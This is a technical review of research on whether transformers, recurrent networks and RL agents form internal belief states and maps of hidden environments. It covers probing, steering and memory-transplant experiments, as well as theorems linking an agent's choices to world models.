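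An architecture that can track a state may not learn to do so from ordinary text. Olmo-3-Hybrid, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters that combines attention with this form of Gated DeltaNet, scored no better than chance on the hardest problems at any length. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well when each step gave a variable a new value, but on problems with swaps they fell to chance once the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

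## Hidden processes whose state stays uncertain

In the shuffling tasks, the list of swaps always determines the order of the objects. In other processes, part of the state stays hidden no matter how long a model observes them, as in the corridor when the walker's moves alternate. A model can then at best form a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Researchers have studied this mostly with hidden Markov models, which are random processes simple enough for researchers to calculate the exact belief after every input.

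### How a belief changes with each symbol

A hidden Markov model has a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a visible symbol and either moves to a new state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose a dealer has two coins. The first lands heads 80% of the time and the second 20%. After each toss, the dealer secretly swaps coins with 10% probability. The hidden state is the coin in use, and the sequence model receives only heads (H) or tails (T).

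For each symbol $x$, a matrix $M^{(x)}$ gives the probability that coin $i$ (the row) produces $x$ and that the dealer then uses coin $j$ (the column):

$$M^{(H)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{(T)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first entry, for example, is 0.8 × 0.9. If $b$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the new belief after symbol $x$ is

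$$b' = \frac{b\,M^{(x)}}{b\,M^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of the symbol itself, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), heads gives (0.37, 0.13), which adds up to 0.5, so the new belief is (0.74, 0.26).

| Tosses so far | Probability that the first coin comes next | Probability of heads next |
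|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| H H | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| H H T | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The probability of each coin depends on the order of the tosses as well as the number of heads and tails. After two heads and a tail, the probability of the first coin is 0.55 if the tail came last and 0.77 if it came first. Even after a long run of heads, this probability stays below 0.88, because the dealer may have just swapped coins.

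### A fractal set of beliefs

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer forms such beliefs when it learns only to predict the next symbol. Its main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits the new state's letter 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

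A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter shrinks the whole triangle toward one corner and distorts it, and the next letter does the same to the result. The beliefs that a sequence of letters can produce therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 10 letters. They then used ordinary linear regression to predict the exact belief from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, for every possible input. The predictions reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

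The pattern emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers randomly shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every input near the center of the triangle, so it can't produce a fractal from arbitrary activations.

In Mess3, though, the next-letter probabilities determine the belief exactly, so any model that predicts well must have the belief in some form just before its output. Finding it there doesn't show that the model represents more than its next prediction requires.

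The researchers therefore used another process, called RRXOR, which generates bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is, but the model needs to keep track of the first bit to predict the third. It also has to infer where each group begins. An optimal predictor passes through 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

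Linear regression could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, but it could recover them from the activations of all the layers together. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched the distances between the true ones ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than the distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network had therefore distinguished histories that give the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for later bits. The absence of these beliefs from the last layer fits the theorem by Hu and colleagues that a perfect next-token predictor doesn't need a full summary there.

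Combining the layers also gives the regression more freedom. It fitted at most 2,046 different inputs, using at least 256 numbers for each. The published cross-validation and shuffling tests cover only Mess3. The early layers may contribute copies of recent bits, and a regression on the bits themselves would show how much of the result depends on the network's calculations.

### Does training create the beliefs, and does the network use them?

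Later studies disagree about how much of a belief probe's accuracy comes from training. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports that regressions recovered the Mess3 beliefs much less accurately from untrained networks than from trained ones. The trained networks included transformers and LSTMs, and both types also learned a process that no finite hidden Markov model can generate but that a single quantum bit can describe. Their activations matched the quantum description. A network's representation thus seems to follow the simplest way to predict its data, even if a mechanism with a different structure produced the data.

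In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) found no such advantage for trained networks. He trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six symbols, and varied how much the symbols revealed about the hidden state. The table shows the KL divergence between the beliefs decoded by the probes and the exact ones (0 is a perfect match).

| How much the symbols reveal | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols only |
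|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Less | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Least | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

In every version, a probe given only the last four symbols did at least as well as a probe on the trained network. These networks trained on only 1,200 sequences, and training stopped once their loss was within 0.02 nats of the best possible. In the version with the least informative symbols, a network could probably reach that loss while barely tracking the state. The result doesn't refute the Mess3 finding, but even the trained networks' $R^2$ of 0.925 in the easiest version wasn't evidence that they had learned to infer beliefs.

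These probe scores don't show that the network uses the beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether it does by steering the same Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They first steered along the directions found by ordinary regression, which decoded the beliefs almost perfectly, but the network's predictions hardly changed.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal component of the activations (a set of directions in which the activations vary independently), the weight is

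$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can then get an enormous weight, even if it has only a faint relation to the belief. In the Mess3 network, one such direction held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. A tiny change along it is enough to satisfy the probe, and the network ignores the change.

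With a suitable penalty, the probe decoded the beliefs about 40 times less accurately, but steering worked mostly as predicted. The gap between the network's predictions and those the new belief implied was about 110 times smaller than with the ordinary probe. So the network's output does depend on a belief-like representation, but the most accurate probe had not found the directions that affect the output.

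Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty based on how well steering worked, which biases the test toward success. They also steered just before the output layer, so the test shows only that the output depends on the belief, which is almost guaranteed if the network predicts Mess3 well. It doesn't show whether the network uses the belief at later steps. Their explanation might account for some of the states in Othello and Rayworld that researchers could decode but not edit. It can't account for all of them, because Brodjian and colleagues' edits in Rayworld also failed when they used directions that didn't come from a probe.

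### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is a chain, in which each belief depends on the one before. A one-layer transformer can't follow this chain because its attention reads only the embeddings of earlier symbols, before the network has calculated any beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention can do instead. It can add up a separate correction for each symbol:

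$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left( b_{z_s} M^{\,d-s} - \pi \right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any input, and $b_{z_s}$ is the belief given only the symbol at position $s$. The matrix $M$ holds the probabilities of moving between hidden states, and each multiplication by $M$ accounts for one move since that symbol.

With the dealer's coins, a single heads raises the probability of the first coin by 0.24, and each further toss shrinks that effect by a fifth. After two heads, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.93, compared with an exact belief of 0.84. After three heads it gives 1.09, which is too high to be a probability. These errors arise because the formula adds the effect each toss would have if it were the only evidence, so a later part of the network has to correct the sum.

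The researchers found this division of labor in one-layer transformers trained on many versions of Mess3. Attention to a symbol $n$ steps back was roughly proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, as the theory predicts, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the set of exact beliefs but closely matched the formula, at least when the symbols were only moderately informative. The MLP then transformed this fractal into a close approximation of the set of exact beliefs.

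The theory also predicted that a model with one attention head would fail when $x$ is above one third. In that range $1-3x$ is negative, so a symbol's influence should switch sign at every step, but attention weights can't be negative. A model with one head did learn only an incomplete version of the beliefs. With two heads, one could supply the positive contributions and the other the negative ones, and the model recovered the correct pattern. This is better evidence about the mechanism than a probe score, because the researchers derived the failure and its remedy from the process.

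These transformers therefore recompute the belief at every token from the original symbols instead of passing it from one token to the next, much as the language models trained on shuffles recomputed the order of the objects. A deeper transformer could reuse some of its earlier calculations, but studying a one-layer model can't show whether it does.

The approximation may also explain why a transformer's beliefs became less accurate late in one very long training run. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original, and their beliefs became steadily more accurate as their predictions improved. In one run that lasted ten times longer still, the error in the beliefs rose again and then seemed to level off. A transformer of limited size can't calculate the exact belief, and Farrugia-Roberts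 suggests that the network was converging on a nearby representation that it could calculate.

### Random walks with a fixed destination

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) distinguishes the information a model needs to predict the next move from what it would need to predict the whole future. A walker starts at the center of an open grid and takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down. It must finish at a fixed point, and every path that does so is equally likely. The model receives up to eight moves and predicts the next one. These moves determine the walker's position, so the only uncertainty is about its future path and, in one version, its destination.

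The researchers used three versions of the walk. In the first, the walker returns to its starting point. In the second, it ends four cells to the left or right of the start, with equal probability. In the third, it returns to the start but must avoid four blocked cells. In all three, the walker's position and the number of steps taken are a sufficient statistic for the rest of the walk.

Predicting only the next step requires less information. In the first version, a walker that has taken two steps right goes left next with a probability of 31%, right with 20%, and up or down with 25% each, because it has to return to the start in the remaining 18 steps. A walker that is back at the start after two steps chooses all four directions equally, and so does one that is back after six. A model could treat these two cases as the same without affecting its next prediction, although the probabilities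 of their later steps differ.

The researchers trained 36 transformers with one or two layers, and each came within 0.015% of the lowest possible loss. They then predicted the activations from the walker's position to measure how much of the activations' variation it explains. The usual probe, which predicts the position from the activations, can succeed even when the position makes up only a small part of them. Just after the first attention block, three numbers explained 86% to 99% of the variation in the main models: the walker's horizontal and vertical displacement, each divided by the number of steps, and the logarithm of the number of steps.

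The attention head gives nearly equal weight to all the moves so far. Left and right contribute opposite vectors, as do up and down, so the average of these vectors is the displacement divided by the number of steps. Information about each move's place in the sequence supplies the time. This is close to the first layer of the corridor shortcut, which tallies moves as if there were no walls. Here there are no walls, so the tally needs no correction.

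The MLP then turns this position code into the probabilities for the next step. The researchers compared models trained on different versions using linear CKA, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same set of states and is 1 for identical arrangements. After attention, similarity between well-trained models of different versions was 0.95 to 0.97, as high as between models of the same version. It fell sharply after the MLP, for example from 0.82 to 0.43 between the first version and one-layer models of the version with obstacles.

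This shared code depends partly on the network's design. Untrained attention often spreads its weight evenly too, so it would average the moves in much the same way. The published comparisons don't include untrained copies, so they don't show how much of the similarity comes from training.

The obstacles provide a test like the one in RRXOR. The blocked cells lie one and three steps to either side of the start, so a walker at the start, or two cells to the left or right of it, can go only up or down, with equal probability. These three positions give the same next prediction but have different futures. The position code after attention still distinguished them.

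In the one-layer models, this extra detail must be a by-product of averaging, which provides the exact position whether or not the next prediction requires it. The network can't be saving the position for later, since later tokens read only the embeddings of earlier moves. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* similarly attributes the detail to attention making the position easy to calculate.

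Recurrent networks do have to save this information. The researchers trained 60 of them, and all predicted about as well as the transformers except some of the smallest ones trained on the obstacle version. Probes could recover the position and the next-step probabilities from the recurrent networks' hidden states. But position and time explained only 48% to 79% of the variation in those states, and no separate stage contained mainly the position.

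The position was thus less clear in the networks that had to carry it forward than in those that could recalculate it. This is partly because a recurrent network stores its memory and prepares its prediction in the same vector, while researchers can examine a transformer's calculation at intermediate layers. A clear map inside a network therefore does not show that the network relies on it as memory.

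### Poker and the cards on the table

Poker has a hidden state that people care about: the cards in the other players' hands. In *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues trained a model based on GPT-2 on text records of more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. Each player has two private cards and shares up to five on the table. The simulated players chose their actions using estimates of their chances of winning, combined with randomly chosen playing styles. The model learned to fill in tokens that the researchers had moved from their original positions to the end of the text.

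Linear probes on the model identified a player's hand rank, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 80% accuracy, and MLP probes did so with about 98%. Another MLP probe predicted the player's chance of winning. For this test, the researchers hid every private card except player one's. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the correct values and so explained about 35% of their variation. Both properties were easiest to decode from the early layers. Kamel and colleagues conclude that the model has developed its own representation of the uncertain game.

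However, hand rank isn't uncertain, because it follows from the player's own cards and those on the table, all of which are in the text. The rarest hands appeared too seldom to test, so the categories mostly depended on how many cards had the same value. A linear probe can't easily check whether two cards match, but an MLP probe can, much as it could combine a disc's owner with the player to move in Othello. The gap between 80% and 98% may therefore come from the probe's own computation. The high accuracy in the first layer also fits this explanation, since the activations there still largely copy the input and the probe could read the cards from them.

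The chance of winning depends on hidden cards, but the visible ones provide much of the information. A pair of aces is strong whatever the opponents hold. The labels came from simulations, and if these dealt the opponents random cards, the correct answer didn't depend on the opponents' bets. A model could then predict it without inferring anything about their cards. The researchers also describe hiding the other players' cards only for this test, so the model may have trained on hands in which it received everyone's cards.

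The study does not report probes on the visible cards alone or on an untrained network, so we cannot tell how much the model adds to its input. The researchers also did not intervene to test whether the model uses either property. They observe that the activations form triangles resembling the Mess3 beliefs, but they colored the points by hand rank, which the visible cards already determine.

In poker, the exact belief is hard to calculate for comparison. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) makes this comparison possible by hiding a variable with eight possible values in ordinary-looking documents. A probe on a language model trained on these documents identified the current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an optimal observer. One control model also guessed the value more often than chance, even though its activations didn't represent the optimal observer's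 belief well, so identifying the most likely state is weaker evidence than matching the whole belief.

A more direct poker test would keep the visible cards fixed and change only the betting. A large raise from a cautious opponent should make it more likely that the opponent holds strong cards, and so lower the player's estimated chance of winning. If a probe trained on labels that account for betting tracked these changes better than the same probe on the raw text, that would be evidence that the model infers something about cards it can't see.

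## Agents that navigate without seeing

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts its weights to increase those rewards. Unlike next-token prediction, this training gives the network no correct answers to imitate, and it does not directly reward the network for forming a map. A map should form in the agent's memory only if it helps the agent earn rewards or is a by-product of something that does.

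### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. An LSTM controls the agent, which can turn by 10 degrees, move forward 25 centimeters or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimeters of the goal. It earns rewards for reaching the goal and for getting closer to it, measured along the shortest walkable route.

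The agent has no camera or touch sensor. At every step it receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its previous action. It never observes the walls directly, so it can detect one only when a step forward moves it less than usual.

The table shows results in houses that were not in the agents' training data. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, and failures count as zero.

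| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| With a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| Wall-following rule with hints | 100% | 46.0% |

The difference in success between the first two agents is within the margin of error. The agent with the camera comes from earlier work and trained on a larger set of houses. An agent using the wall-following rule heads straight for the goal, follows any wall it hits, and gets a hint about whether to turn left or right. The blind agent also follows walls, but it takes more efficient routes than the rule produces, even though it gets no hints.

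In another experiment, a blind agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates, so its position and the goal's were enough to determine the shortest route. The agent took nearly the shortest routes (99% efficiency) without following walls, but it never reached the goal in a new house. It had apparently memorized the training house in its weights. Because it trained in only one house, its failure elsewhere is weak evidence about complete observation in general.

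Wijmans and colleagues tested how much of the past the original agent uses by resetting its memory at every step and running the network on only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agent almost never succeeded, although that observation contained both its position and the goal. Its performance kept improving until it had about 1,000 observations, which cover 89 meters of walking on average.

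These resets create conditions that never occurred in training, so they don't measure the memory's length exactly. Agents trained with a fixed limit did better than the original agent under the same limit. But even agents trained with a 256-step limit, the longest that was practical to train with, did not match an agent with unlimited memory. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) similarly reports that agents in a simulated foraging world learned to return directly to places they had visited, and that agents without recurrence performed much worse.

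### Moving one agent's memory into another

To find out whether an agent's long memory held a map or just a record of the route, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second agent after the first had reached its goal. The second agent started from the same place and had to reach the same goal. It had the same design but its own weights, learned while receiving such memories.

The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. The memory accounts for only some of this gain, partly because the researchers left out the 5% of routes on which the first agent had failed. Two control groups give a fairer comparison. One started with an empty memory, and the other with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the first agent's route. With the trained memory, path efficiency was 13 points higher than with either control, and the success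 rate was 4 points higher. The untrained memory was no better than an empty one, so the benefit doesn't come from traces of the input that any LSTM would retain.

The second agent skipped many of the first agent's detours. It also did equally well at going from the goal back to the start, which would be hard with only a recording of the first agent's actions.

These results don't clearly show whether the memory contains a map or only a route. On routes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path lay an average of 0.32 meters from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 0.55 meters on the way back. The researchers conclude that the memory includes inferences about free space the first agent never crossed. But these distances are only one or two steps, so the second agent could have followed a remembered route closely and cut its corners.

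The transplant is also closer to a powerful probe than to activation swapping, because the second agent learned to extract whatever was useful from the first agent's memory. The result shows that this memory contains information about the route or the house, but not how the first agent uses it.

### Decoding collisions and floor maps

A linear probe on the agent's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, which is too low a baseline if collisions are much rarer than steps without one. Still, the probe isn't just reading a copy of the latest input, because that observation alone doesn't reveal a collision. The network has to compare its new position with the previous one.

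The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor map from the agent's final memory, covering everything within 2.5 meters of its route. They measured each map's overlap with the true map, which is the area marked free on both divided by the area marked free on either. The overlap averaged 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for an untrained agent's.

The study reports no observation baseline, such as a decoder that receives the list of positions along the route. That decoder could mark every visited place as free and fill in the rest from how houses are usually laid out. The decoder that read the agent's memory seems to have done this too, since it often drew a second wall parallel to one the agent had walked along, as in a corridor. The comparison with an untrained agent shows that training made the layout easier to decode, but not how much more of the layout can be decoded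 from the memory than from the route.

The memory was also selective. Another decoder, which estimated the agent's earlier positions, was less accurate for those on detours than for others.

### Did the sighted agent keep a map?

Wijmans and colleagues repeated only the map decoding on an agent with a depth camera. Maps decoded from the untrained agent's memory scored slightly higher on overlap (42.9%, against 40.1% for the trained agent), but the trained agent's maps scored higher on accuracy averaged over free and blocked areas (61.8% against 53.1%). The researchers did not try the transplant, because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest routes and a second agent would have little to gain. They report no collision probe for the sighted agent.

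They suggest that a camera allows simpler solutions than building a map, since the agent can fill in the details by looking. This resembles the lookup explanation for the BabyAI model with complete observations. But the evidence here is weaker, because the blind and sighted agents had different networks and were trained in different houses. The experiment doesn't establish that the sighted agent stored less of the layout.

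An agent with a camera can still need memory. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a sighted robot over 262 runs in a real building. They found that the robot's memory held parts of the scene's structure and fairly precise plans for a short distance ahead.

### Changing a blind robot's memory

A more direct test is to change an agent's memory while its surroundings stay the same. *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated four-legged robot that senses its joints and motion but has no camera. The robot walks into a blocked branch of a maze, retreats, and later has to choose a branch at a junction. A recurrent network compresses the robot's sensor history into 32 numbers, and a second network uses these numbers and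 the current navigation inputs to choose the robot's movements.

The researchers paired runs in which the robot reached the junction in the same position and at the same speed but had found opposite branches blocked. They then changed only the 32 numbers:

| Memory at the junction | Choices that fit the history in memory |
|---|---|
| The robot's own | 100% |
| Reset to a history without contact | 49% |
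| Taken from the paired run | 100% |

With the other run's memory, the robot walked into the blocked branch every time. Its current inputs were the same, so this is strong evidence that the stored information determines the choice. But the memory fades, and accuracy fell to 70% when the choice came 20 seconds after the contact and to chance after 30 seconds.

The robot learned this memory with the help of a teacher network, not from rewards alone. The researchers first used rewards to train the teacher, which received a map showing where the robot had been and only those walls it had touched. They then trained the robot's network to reproduce the teacher's actions and its 32-number summary of the map.

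When Feng and colleagues instead gave the teacher the full map, the map helped it solve every layout, but the robot trained on the teacher's example chose the open branch only 81% of the time, down from 100%. Untouched walls influenced the teacher's choices, but the robot's sensors could not detect them.

### Remembering what affects the reward

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the total future reward after each possible action. They then estimated the mutual information between the network's memory, or hidden state $h$, and the exact belief $b$ calculated by Bayes' rule. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

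Mutual information is hard to calculate for vectors with many entries. The researchers therefore trained another network, $T$, to give high scores to hidden states and beliefs from the same moment and low scores to randomly matched pairs. These scores give a lower bound:

$$I(h;b) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[T(h,b)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\left[e^{T(h,b)}\right].$$

In one environment, the agent walks along a corridor and turns up or down at the end to find a treasure. Only its first observation shows which way to turn. There are 51 positions and two possible locations for the treasure, which makes 102 states. If all are equally likely, identifying the state takes $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5 bits.

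Storing which way to turn takes only one of those bits. The rest identify the agent's position. Future rewards lose 2% of their value with each step, so the network needs the distance to the treasure to estimate the future reward correctly. A network trained only to choose the right action might store less.

In the corridor, networks whose memories contained more information about the belief also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was weaker in three other environments, ranging from 0.53 in a longer version of the corridor to 0.60. Both quantities rise during training, so the correlation doesn't prove that the extra information caused the better performance.

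Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that changed at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, information about the relevant variables rose and information about the irrelevant ones fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned the best policy. The BabyAI model trained without instructions similarly didn't retain colors, which were no help in predicting its actions.

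But the networks kept some irrelevant information. With four irrelevant variables, the memory contained more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them. Mutual information also counts information stored in forms the network can't use, and the researchers did not change the hidden states to test whether the network used it.

### Tracking position on a grid

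The blind agents in the simulated houses received their position at every step. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) studies transformers that have to work out their position from their moves. These models learned by prediction instead of reward. Their input describes a walk on a grid 64 cells wide, alternating between each move and the content of the cell reached, which is either one of 16 objects or nothing. The objects are placed at random, so a model can predict them reliably only when the walk returns to a cell, and the test scores only those predictions.

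| Model | Sequences like those in training | Longer sequences, emptier grids |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, 1 layer | 46% | 39% |
| Standard transformer, 4 layers | 82% | 68% |
| MapFormer, movement in one dimension | 66% | 62% |
| MapFormer, movement in two dimensions | 100% | 99% |

The standard transformer uses rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's place in the sequence. A MapFormer instead learns how far each token should rotate the vectors and adds up these rotations:

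$$\theta_t = \omega \sum_{s \le t} \Delta_s.$$

Here $\Delta_s$ is the movement that the model assigns to token $s$, and $\omega$ sets the scale. After training, the model assigned objects a movement close to zero and opposite moves opposite values, although the researchers had not labeled which tokens were moves. When the walker returns to a cell, the total therefore returns to its earlier value, and attention can find what was there before.

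The one-layer transformer's failure isn't surprising, because it needs attention once to add up the moves and again to find an earlier token with the same total. The four-layer model is a better test, and it partly succeeds, but its accuracy falls on longer sequences. Standard transformers can track a position over short walks, as the models trained on random walks with a fixed destination did for up to eight moves, but in these experiments they did not learn a map they could use reliably over long walks. Rambaud and colleagues did not test larger standard transformers on this task, so the limit may depend partly on size.

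### What an agent's choices reveal about its environment

Researchers can also look for knowledge of an environment in an agent's choices instead of its memory. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent reveal the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, and that every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and doesn't choose at random.

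For each goal with up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the corridor's floor is slippery, so that a step right from cell 3 succeeds with probability 0.7. An agent in cell 1 can meet its goal in two ways. It can step left first and then succeed in at most $k$ of ten attempts to step right from cell 3, or it can step right first and then succeed in more than $k$. The second option is more likely to work when $k$ is 6 (65% against 35%), and the first when $k$ is 7 (62% against 38%). The best agent's first step therefore changes from right to left as $k$ goes from 6 to 7, which shows that the probability is near 0.7.

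If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the slippery step, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of up to 201 subgoals would reveal the probability to within 0.05. Longer goals reduce the error even if the agent often fails. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can choose perfectly for goals about the next state even if its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

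They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theorem predicts, although every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem concerns an agent's answers to queries, not its activations. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show where the network holds the information or whether the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also concerns the rules by which states change, not a record of the current state. An agent that receives the full state at every step could know those rules and still read the current state from its input.

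### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that don't observe the full state. With random choices, $\delta$ must be below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin between the two bets every time, which would meet the requirement but reveal nothing. The new bound is

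$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts in the bet, which requires goals with $2n+1$ subgoals. With 100 attempts (201 subgoals), the bound for the slippery step is about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't choose at random.

Cifuentes also proved that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Each goal needs only two alternative sequences of subgoals, such as succeeding every time in one number of attempts or failing every time in another. The error then shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

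The same bound as for random choices holds under partial observation, even if every state produces the same observation. An agent in that situation can never tell where it is, but it doesn't need to know after its first step. The goals have no time limit, so it can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. Its only real decision is the first step, and to choose well it must know which bet is more likely to succeed.

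The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. The experimenter can check whether the walker stepped right from cell 3, but the agent may succeed without being able to tell. The theorem shows that an agent which performed well on these goals would have to know the probabilities, but it doesn't explain how the agent could learn them if its observations never revealed them. If the goals referred to observations instead, and all observations were the same, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly.

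Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take a different approach to partial observation. They assume that the experimenter can restart the environment and recreate earlier histories, and they recover the rules for how observations change, rather than those for the hidden states. For a blind agent in a house, those rules would cover whether the next step forward will change its position. An agent could predict that from its history without a floor map in its memory.

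## Video models and objects that leave the view

A camera shows only part of a scene. When it turns away from a moving object, a model that predicts the next frame has to infer the object's position from earlier frames, though it can still observe the positions of visible objects directly. Rayworld's vanishing discs posed the same problem, but its probe scores didn't separate hidden discs from visible ones.

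### A map with built-in motion

Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Equivariant World Models*, designed a video model called FloWM for scenes like this. Its memory is a map of the floor around the agent, with 33 × 33 cells that each hold 256 learned features. FloWM keeps five copies of the map, one for objects that stand still and one for each of the four directions in which an object can move by one cell per step. The copy for velocity $\nu$ changes as follows:

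$$h_{t+1}(\nu) = T_{a_t}^{-1}\,\psi_1(\nu)\cdot U\big[h_t(\nu),\, E(f_t, h_t)\big].$$

Here $E$ encodes the camera frame $f_t$, and $U$ writes the result into the cells in view. Then $\psi_1(\nu)$ shifts each copy by one step at its velocity $\nu$, and $T_{a_t}^{-1}$ shifts or turns the map to offset the agent's movement $a_t$. If a block moving right leaves the view, the copy for that direction keeps moving its features one cell per step. A small learned layer mixes the copies, because when a block bounces off a wall, its features have to move to the copy for the opposite direction.

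The researchers built in the map's motion, but the network still had to learn to write each block into the right cell, and they trained it only to predict frames. In a simulated room of sliding blocks, FloWM received 70 frames and predicted the next 70 with a mean squared error of 0.0006. Without the separate velocities, the error was 0.0076. The error was 0.0118 for a diffusion transformer, which generates frames by gradually removing noise, and 0.0164 for a recurrent network without a map, whose predictions blurred into an average of many blocks. So a network that has to carry information forward doesn't necessarily learn to do it well.

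### Two probes that disagree

Lillemark and colleagues also trained a probe that located the blocks from FloWM's memory with 96% accuracy. McMillen and Yilmaz tested the released model with two probes of very different sizes to find out how much of the computation the probe does itself.

In their version of the room, six blocks of different colors slide one cell per step and bounce off walls 16 cells apart. The agent moves one cell or turns 90 degrees at each step, and its camera covers 60 degrees. FloWM receives 70 frames with the agent's actions, and then only the actions for another 70 steps. At each of the last 70 steps, a probe predicts the exact cell that contains each block. Random guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

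The single-cell probe applies the same linear function, with 1,282 parameters, to each cell's features separately, so it can find a block only if the memory stores it in the correct cell. The convolutional probe reads the whole map and has about 7 million parameters for each color, more than half as many as FloWM.

| Probe | Blocks in view | Blocks out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell | 95.7% | 66.1% |
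| Convolutional | 96.5% | 88.6% |

For blocks in view, the larger, convolutional probe has almost no advantage, so the memory already holds the position in the right cell in a simple form. For blocks out of view, about a quarter of the convolutional probe's correct answers depend on combining neighboring cells or combining features nonlinearly. The memory contains enough information to locate these blocks, but the probe has to compute some of the positions from it. Because the convolutional probe both reads more cells and is more flexible, the comparison can't show which kind of combination matters.

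It also doesn't show that the information is useless to FloWM. The part of the network that draws the next frame reads many cells at once too, so it might be able to do the same work when a block comes back into view.

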